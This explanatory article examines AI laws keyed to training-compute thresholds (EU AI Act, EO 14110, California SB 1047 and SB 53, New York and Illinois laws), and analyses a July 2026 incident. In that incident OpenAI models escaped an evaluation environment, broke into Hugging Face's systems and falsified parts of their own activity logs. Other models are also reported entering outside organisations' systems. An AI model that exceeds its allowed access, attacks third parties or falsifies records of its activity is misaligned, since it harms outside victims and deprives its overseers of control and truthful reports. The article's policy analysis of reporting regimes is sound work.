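# AI rules tied to technical thresholds that go out of date

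## Why AI laws count training operations

Several AI laws apply only to models above a certain size, which lawmakers usually define by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This cutoff is called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train. In the United States, an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025. Lawmakers use training computation as a proxy for danger because it is easy to count and because they expect a model that took more computation to be more capable, and a more capable model to be more dangerous.

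### Proxies and triggers

Drink-driving law works in a similar way. To prevent crashes, legislators want to keep people who are unfit to drive off the road, but fitness is hard to judge fairly at the roadside. The law therefore uses the concentration of alcohol in the driver's blood as a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what legislators care about. In most American states, a driver who reaches 0.08 per cent commits an offence. That figure is the trigger, the condition that brings the legal consequences into effect.

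Because the harm, the proxy and the trigger are separate things, a rule can miss dangerous cases and catch harmless ones. An exhausted but sober driver may be as dangerous as a drunk one and will still pass the alcohol test. Lawyers call this under-inclusion, meaning that the rule misses cases its makers had in mind. The opposite error is over-inclusion, as when a driver slightly over the limit is guilty even though they might have driven home without trouble. Legislators accept both errors because drivers can know in advance what the rule requires, and police officers can apply it without arguing about each driver's reflexes.

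In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler divide the design of an AI threshold rule into five questions, listed here with their sample answers: which risks to counter (large-scale harm to society), which models could pose them (advanced general-purpose models), which metric identifies those models (training compute), at what value of the metric the risks begin (10^26 operations), and what developers above that value must do (reporting, testing and risk assessment). A legislature can choose a suitable value for one year's models and still find, some years later, that the metric no longer identifies the models it meant to regulate.

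### What the number counts

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. The abbreviations are easy to confuse. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, while FLOP/s is the number of such operations a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed.

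Nobody has to count operations one by one. The standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D the number of tokens (the fragments of text, often a word or part of one, on which the developer trains it). The derivation is in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, the model first runs forward to predict what comes next, at a cost of about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again. Two operations plus four makes six for every parameter and every token. The estimate leaves out a further cost that depends on how long a passage the model reads at once, because in large models that cost is comparatively small.

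Meta has published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Meta reports the same total, which equals the output of some 200,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week. This puts the model at almost four times the European threshold but less than two fifths of the American one.

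Researchers still use the formula. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies it to more than a dozen open-weight models. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, comes out at 1.7 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of the European threshold. Trinity Large is harder to count because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only 13 billion of the 400 billion parameters. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 operations using 13 billion parameters, but about 4 × 10^25 using all 400 billion, which is above the European threshold. The smaller figure is the right count, since the chips never carried out the extra operations. It is less clear whether it is also the better guide to what the model can do.

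### What recommended compute to lawmakers

The case for compute begins with scaling laws, patterns that researchers have found in training many models. As developers use more computation, with more parameters and data to match, a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls along a fairly smooth curve. Useful abilities tend to improve too, though much less smoothly. The Institute for Law and AI cites the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in which early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Such jumps make it hard to predict any one ability from compute, but they also give regulators a reason to look hardest at the largest training runs, where an ability that no earlier model had will probably appear first.

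Compute is also known before training starts. A developer can calculate 6ND from the training plans, and anyone about to spend millions of dollars on chips will already have done so. This lets a regulator attach duties to the training itself, such as protecting the unfinished model against theft. Test scores and user counts are available too late for that. The European Commission gave a similar reason in its 2025 guidelines on the AI Act, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. It said that compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure that providers can estimate without much difficulty.

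Outsiders can check the number of training operations afterwards. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, and they can use those records to confirm roughly how many operations a customer bought without seeing the training data or the model's design. The number is also harder to lower on purpose than a benchmark score, at least for a developer with fixed methods, because cutting the computation makes the model worse.

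Finally, large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and failed experiments. The Institute for Law and AI counts two models above 10^23 operations in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it wrote, which gives an idea of how many universities and start-ups a low threshold would cover. This protection weakens over time because compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years on the chips that AI developers use.

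Of these properties, only the correlation with capability has to do with danger. The rest make a rule easy to administer. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critical account of American AI security policy, argues that officials defined the most advanced AI by training operations, cluster size and chip performance mainly because they could measure those inputs, and that they neglected its observed effects. This is a little unfair, because a trigger has to be measurable, and the defenders of compute did offer evidence for the correlation. Still, the correlation is the part of their case most likely to go out of date. Operations will be as easy to count in ten years as they are now, but the capability that a given number of them produces has been changing as training methods improve.

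### The first-filter argument

Supporters of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler write that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that each of these links is loose, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. On some tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones for a time. How much harm a capable model does also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something fails.

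Heim and Koessler therefore argue that the cruder a metric is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties attached to it should be. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions can start at the threshold, so long as the developer may drop them once tests find little danger. The Institute for Law and AI likewise treats the threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler don't want most AI rules to depend on compute, because unfair hiring software and breaches of privacy and copyright do harm however much compute was used in training.

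Regulators in other fields also use numerical thresholds as initial filters, and exceeding one does not establish harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and orders a fuller study only if it does. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union has to assess the systemic risks it creates.

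Another argument for compute thresholds is that they narrow down which models to test. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill with a compute threshold in September 2024 and asked whether the law should be based on actual risks instead. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, answered that somebody must still decide which models to test. Testing every new model for dangerous abilities would take thousands of expensive evaluations, most of them on models that plainly lack such abilities, and only the largest companies could afford it.

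Compute is one of three quantities a threshold might be based on. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares them and gives each a different function.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example | Suggested function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act | First filter for scrutiny and basic precautions |
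| Capability | What a model can do in tests | A set level of hacking ability in a company's safety policy | Main trigger for further safeguards |
| Risk | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm | A one-in-a-billion limit per flight-hour for catastrophic failures in US aviation | Ideal standard, still too unreliable to decide alone |

Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds are, and risk thresholds more closely still, but capability is harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder to measure than capability. Testers can't measure a model's abilities until the model exists. They also struggle to prove that an ability is absent, and a company may prefer a test that its model will fail, because failing suggests that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Risk is harder to estimate for AI than for other industries, which have records of past accidents,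 because almost no records exist for the gravest AI risks. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk estimates when choosing capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

The filter is therefore a reasonable answer to over-inclusion. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the tests can clear it, and the developer has lost some time and money. Under-inclusion is harder to fix, because a dangerous model below the threshold is never tested. Heim and Koessler suggest adding a margin. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would, so a regulator could allow for future refinements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. A lower threshold would also catch more of the harmless models that a high one was supposed to exclude.

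### Hooker's objection

In July 2024 Hooker, the head of the research arm of the language-model developer Cohere, published an early and detailed case against compute thresholds. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that fixed limits on speed and blood alcohol work because the effects of what they measure are stable, so alcohol will affect drivers next year much as it does now. The relation between compute and performance keeps changing, so a fixed compute threshold will soon be set at the wrong level.

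Part of the evidence comes from small models that beat large ones. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 per cent to 77 per cent in two years. These comparisons show that better data and methods can outweigh size, but they are limited evidence about thresholds. They are based on parameter counts, which are only one factor in the compute estimate 6ND, and a small model trained for long enough can use a great deal of compute. None of the four models had crossed 10^25 operations, and in 2024 the comparisons were no evidence that a dangerous model had fallen below a legal threshold.

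Hooker's point about work done after training has held up better. A developer can improve a model's results by letting it reason at length before it answers, having it produce many answers and keeping the best, or giving it search tools and long documents to read. These methods add little or nothing to the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the compute thresholds two years later and found that none of them yet addressed inference, the computation a model uses when it answers or acts. It gives a hypothetical example of an ability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that compensates with more computation during use. A gap of that size would move a model from the American threshold to well below the European one.

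Other objections concern the choice of number. Scaling laws predict loss, but regulators need predictions of specific dangerous abilities, which researchers have not been good at making. Hooker wrote that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other figure. Two models trained with equal compute count as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Once a threshold triggers legal duties, developers also have a reason to keep their compute below it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Hooker warned that a threshold set too high becomes "decorative", and proposed one that changes with the field and combines several measures, possibly including compute.

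Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, arguing that a filter can be crude if it only starts an inquiry. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken slowly, giving regulators time to adjust, and doubted that refinements after training would let a model skip several generations of scaling. The two sides partly agree. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of Hooker's case for policymakers, concedes that compute thresholds are not "entirely without merit", and the defenders accept that the figures will need revision. They disagree about how quickly compute will become a worse proxy for risk, and whether anyone will revise the thresholds in time.

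A fixed threshold is awkward to correct because it can become too high and too low at the same time. Better methods make capable models possible below it, while growing spending pushes more models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models over 10^25 operations and 81 over 10^26 by the end of 2028. Lowering the threshold would capture some of the models it misses but add to a growing caseload. Raising it would reduce the caseload but miss more capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the veto, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and asks policymakers to provide for changing both the number and, if necessary, the metric.

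More inspectors and heavier fines would not fix an outdated threshold. A fully staffed agency could check every report from developers above the threshold and punish every late filing, and still miss a harmful model from a company that never had to file.

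## The American 10^26 line, from a 2023 order to the Hugging Face incident

President Biden introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into American rules with Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets a president demand information from industries important to national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected a model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.

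The order defined a dual-use foundation model mostly by its capabilities. The definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that did well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and evading human control through deception. No company can be sure before training that a model will fit this description, and the order left the Commerce Department to write the technical conditions that would determine who had to report. Until the department did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations".

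For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the placeholder was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Officials evidently thought that what a model learned from mattered as well as how much computation it took. Companies also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 320,000 A100 chips. A cluster of that size at full speed would reach the main threshold in

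10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

or about twelve days.

The order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. The usual explanation is that it was just above the computation used to train the largest models then known. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. On that estimate, the order required no report on GPT-4 and would have first applied to models a generation or so later. That was sensible for a rule meant to give the government early notice of larger models, but the order did not find that danger begins at 10^26.

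In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports and keep the 10^26 threshold for models. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the department never replaced the placeholder.

### California copies the number

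By then the threshold had already appeared in a California bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The first version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and also models that could be expected to perform about as well on standard benchmarks. Legislators removed the performance criterion, which would have let the law keep up with improvements in training methods but made it harder to predict which models were covered.

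They replaced it with a cost test. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computation cost more than $100 million. Developers who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further for some purpose) came under the bill once they had used 3 × 10^25 operations. The later text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in the AGORA database of AI legislation, adds the condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

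The cost test would have raised the bill's effective threshold over time. Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations implies that $100 million buys roughly 1.4 × 10^26, so cost rather than the number of operations would have decided which new models the bill covered. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 operations two years later. The bill also raised its dollar amounts each year with inflation, which would have pushed the effective threshold up a little faster. A state agency was to revise the definition every year from 2027, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service.

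SB 1047 would have required developers of models that met this test to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, pay for an outside audit every year and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

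Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that kept the 10^26 threshold. According to a second analysis by the California Assembly, legislators had reduced the bill's scope to meet opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and raised the revenue figure that defines a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign approaches by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds this pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that became law stayed close to what AI companies already did.

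### Who owes what under SB 53

The enacted text of *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). A company that builds on an earlier model must therefore add its own operations to those already used.

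Anyone who trains such a model, or starts training one intending to pass 10^26, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers of any size must publish a short transparency report when they release a new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them or, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

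A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

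The revenue test exempts a small company that spends heavily on one training run from the costlier duties. It doesn't bring a wealthy company's smaller models under those duties, which apply only when both tests are met. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation might then be necessary.

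Analysts disagreed about how many models the law covered when it passed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, cited outside estimates that a few had crossed 10^26. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the number at zero, though it counted five to eight companies within the law's reach. It also placed the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs, which can't be right, because Llama 3.1 405B had come within a factor of three of the threshold in 2024 and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a particular company had crossed the line, because most leading developers do not publish how much compute they use for training.

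New York and Illinois followed California. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in computation, and some cheaper models trained on the outputs of those. Governor Hochul signed it that December after agreeing changes with legislators, and the amended law replaces the spending threshold with California's revenue figure. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds provisions on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in all three states' laws. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

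| Rule | Status | Coverage | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Reports to the Commerce Department on training, security and red-team tests |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed September 2024 | Models above 10^26 that cost over $100 million to train | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audits, incident reports within 72 hours |
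| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10^26, with extra duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published framework and summaries of internal risk |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 2027 | Models above 10^26 from developers above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
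| SB 315, Illinois | Takes effect January 2027 | Models above 10^26 from developers above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, incident reports, yearly independent audits from 2028 |

### July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible (Fortune, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a second that OpenAI described as even more capable. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, attributes the intrusion mainly to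 a research model that it used only internally.

SB 53 had been in force for half a year, and its legislative findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that justified it. Yet the state office that would have received a report said OpenAI did not have to file one. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a state legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

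Snow used that phrase to refer to the kind of incident that a developer must report, though it is easy to misread in a law with a compute threshold. A spokesperson for the same office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity breach. Neither official is reported to have mentioned how much computation OpenAI used to train the models.

### The four kinds of reportable incident

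SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. Another is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its models for a time, but nobody has reported that the intrusion killed or hurt anyone, so it fits neither description.

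A third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The act defines catastrophic risk by type and size. The July events fit the type well, because the definition includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's evasion of its developer's control. The size requirement is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. No published account of the break-in comes near either figure. Counting a smaller harm would strain the definition, because a risk of a billion-dollar loss has not materialised when the loss is small. A lawyer could still argue that any harm from the right type of event is enough, since the figures define the risk and the incident clause refers only to "harm".

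The remaining kind covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it requires no injury or damage. OpenAI's position is most open to argument here, and some of the evidence fits the description. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

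The clause applies only if the deception happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models were in an evaluation, but it tested cybersecurity skill and did not call for deceiving OpenAI. The exception does not obviously apply if "this behavior" means deception, though OpenAI has a better case if it means the hacking that the test was meant to measure. The risk condition is just as uncertain, because the act gives no method for deciding when a small-scale failure shows that deaths or billion-dollar losses have become more likely. Models able to escape a test and attack another company have arguably shown this, but investigators concluded that the intrusion was aimed at the answers to a test, which could also be seen as weak evidence of mass harm.

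The state's conclusion is therefore straightforward for the three clauses that depend on harm, but debatable for the one about deception. Snow's reported testimony includes no explanation of how the office dealt with that clause.

### Models that nobody has released

Much of the commentary instead offers the explanation that SB 53 does not apply to models still in training or under test. Mission Local, for instance, says the reporting duty covers only incidents outside an evaluation, but the statute includes that limit only in its clause on deception. If a developer lost control of a frontier model under evaluation and the model then injured someone, the developer would have to report it.

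Other parts of the act confirm that legislators had unreleased models in mind. The state's reporting form must include a field for whether an incident involved internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight, and the periodic summaries to the Office of Emergency Services cover only internal use. Some of what went wrong at OpenAI may therefore belong in one of its required summaries, but the public would not see it there because the act exempts those summaries from California's public records law.

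Release matters mainly for transparency reports, which are due when a developer deploys a model. Lending a model to an outside party chiefly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. A smaller difficulty is that a frontier model is defined as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model halfway through its run may not yet qualify, even though its developer became a frontier developer when the run began. An incident early in training could fall into that gap. Nothing published suggests that this was why OpenAI escaped the duty in July.

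However, the stage at which a duty begins matters a great deal for prevention. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI admitted seeing models escape their test environment in late May and letting the evaluation continue. If California had required a report of the escape itself, the 15-day deadline would have fallen around mid-June, some weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The report alone would not have stopped the evaluation, but the state would have known of the problem while there was still time to ask about it.

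### Did the compute line matter?

The reporting duty covers only frontier models. For a foundation model trained with fewer operations, SB 53 encourages the developer to report an incident but does not require it, however serious the incident is. If both OpenAI models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, OpenAI had no duty to report, however the state interpreted the other definitions.

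It is not publicly known whether the models were below the 10^26 line. Their abilities do not settle the question, because better training methods can produce a capable model with fewer operations. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for incident reports. It makes at least as much sense to read the remark as being about computation, since a company cannot meet an incident threshold before it has had an incident. Either way, she was describing September 2025, so her remark does not establish what OpenAI was training in 2026.

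The two possible causes can be separated by changing one part of the law at a time. If California had set its compute threshold low enough to be sure of covering both models, OpenAI would still have had nothing to report under the state's reading, because the event would still not have been a critical safety incident. If California had instead kept 10^26 but removed the words "causing death or bodily injury" after "loss of control", OpenAI would have had to report the incident, provided that either responsible model was above the line. The definition of an incident was therefore enough to rule out a required report whatever the models' size, and the compute threshold may or may not have been a second obstacle. The case is good evidence that SB 53 required too much harm before a report was due, but weak evidence that 10^26 had gone out of date.

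SB 53 did not cover the other incidents of that summer either, according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also entered outside organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the takeover of a German website in May. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. It treats this as a sign of important gaps in existing reporting rules.

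### The same event under European law

OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable under the act but warn that future incidents may not be.

A break-in that hurts nobody fits the European reporting duty far more easily than it fits California's SB 53. Article 55 of the act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class that includes models presumed to qualify because of their training compute, to report serious incidents without undue delay. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, with no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. The code of practice for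 these providers, which OpenAI has signed, lists cyberattacks involving a model among the serious security breaches to report, with a first report due within five days.

Constantin's article on the missed signals raises the possibility that European law does not cover the unreleased model that OpenAI chiefly blames. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI describes this model as internal only. However, the code of practice calls on its signatories to track serious incidents over a model's whole life cycle. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and if OpenAI had placed that model on the European market, the exclusion would be harder to invoke for the incident as a whole. OpenAI's notification does not settle the matter, because a cautious company may report an event that it had no duty to report. Other developers may be less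 cautious, which is a reason to take the warning from Herbosch and Bastians seriously.

The outcomes in Europe and California differed because the two define a reportable event differently. Nothing in the published accounts supports crediting Europe's compute threshold, which is a tenth of California's. The European duty to notify did not lead to a full inquiry, since the EU, as GovAI notes, does not require an independent external investigation after an incident.

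### Proposals for changing SB 53

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the act, which it had earlier opposed. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, and asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

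The proposed definition would change more than the extension to training and evaluation would. SB 53 already covers many incidents with unreleased models, but only if someone gets hurt, and OpenAI's wording would remove that condition for attacks on outsiders. It would very probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Whether it would have covered the escapes in late May is less certain, because a model can leave its test environment without touching a third party's confidential information. Coverage would depend on how broadly officials read "could". None of the reported requests would change the 10^26 threshold.

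Wiener thinks the state gave up the better law in 2024. He told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text partly supports him. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of several ways, including a model autonomously doing something no user had requested and the critical failure of technical controls. An incident could qualify even if it hurt no one. OpenAI could still have disputed that the break-in increased the risk of critical harm, which the bill defined at the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

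However, SB 1047 used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and added the $100 million cost test, so a model too small for SB 53 would also have been too small for SB 1047, unless the state agency had changed the figure in the meantime. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group whose sister organisation helped sponsor the bill, argued more broadly that mandatory audits and a duty to take precautions could have prevented losses of control of this kind. That is possible, but nobody can test it. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed the bill, told Mission Local that they did not regret doing so, and Khanna said that regulation belonged at the federal level.

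Newsom responded in September with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its recitals refer to AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols, and to apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. In November, the state's Government Operations Agency published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from experts Newsom had convened under the order. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, widen incident reporting, and give officials the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

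None of these listed recommendations would change the 10^26 line. Newsom's office justifies them by citing the escapes from test environments and the prospect of AI that improves itself, so they don't show that California blames the compute threshold for the missing report in July. The recommendations could still make the threshold matter less. If baseline standards applied to every AI company, a developer would have to meet them regardless of its training compute or revenue, and the 10^26 line would at most determine which developers had additional obligations.

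*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report published a week earlier by the Carnegie Endowment, treats which companies to cover and how to handle information about incidents as separate decisions for California. It urges the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 separately requires the Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model and advise the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether 10^26 still identifies the models at the frontier.

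## Frontier models trained below the line: the effect of better algorithms

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan explained that training methods have improved so fast that the amount of computation is no longer an adequate guide to what a model can do, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the computation behind Claude and that many of the models used much less than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

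Kaplan and McCandlish, who raised these doubts about compute, did much to establish its importance. Both helped write *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the 2020 paper behind the formula 6ND.

Anthropic had earlier led people to expect larger training runs. In early 2025 it contacted Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had written about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to say that this was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $30 million buys roughly 4 × 10^25, so a much bigger successor could easily have crossed the threshold. Some of the 2026 models may have, but most did not.

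### What Anthropic did not disclose

Anthropic did not name the models below the threshold or give a figure for any of them, and it left much of its counting method unexplained. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed that the totals include post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training that follows a model's initial training on text. California's SB 53 also counts post-training. It is still unclear whether each new version's total includes the operations used for the earlier version it was built from, as SB 53 requires, and whether Anthropic counted the operations other models used to generate training data.

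Outsiders can't reliably fill these gaps. One participant in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, had previously estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure Nesov suggested what might bring the figure down: about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion, and 60 training tokens per parameter instead of 120. The formula 6ND then gives

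6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations,

about a quarter of the earlier estimate. Nesov's inputs are guesses, based partly on what it seems to cost Anthropic to run the models. Modest changes to two of them moved Opus 4 from three times the threshold to below it.

Nesov also points out that "most" allows exceptions. The disclosure is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, having taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. On this reading, the models below the threshold include several versions of Opus 4 and possibly Opus 5.0. That is plausible, but it depends on the same kind of guesswork that overestimated Opus 4's training compute.

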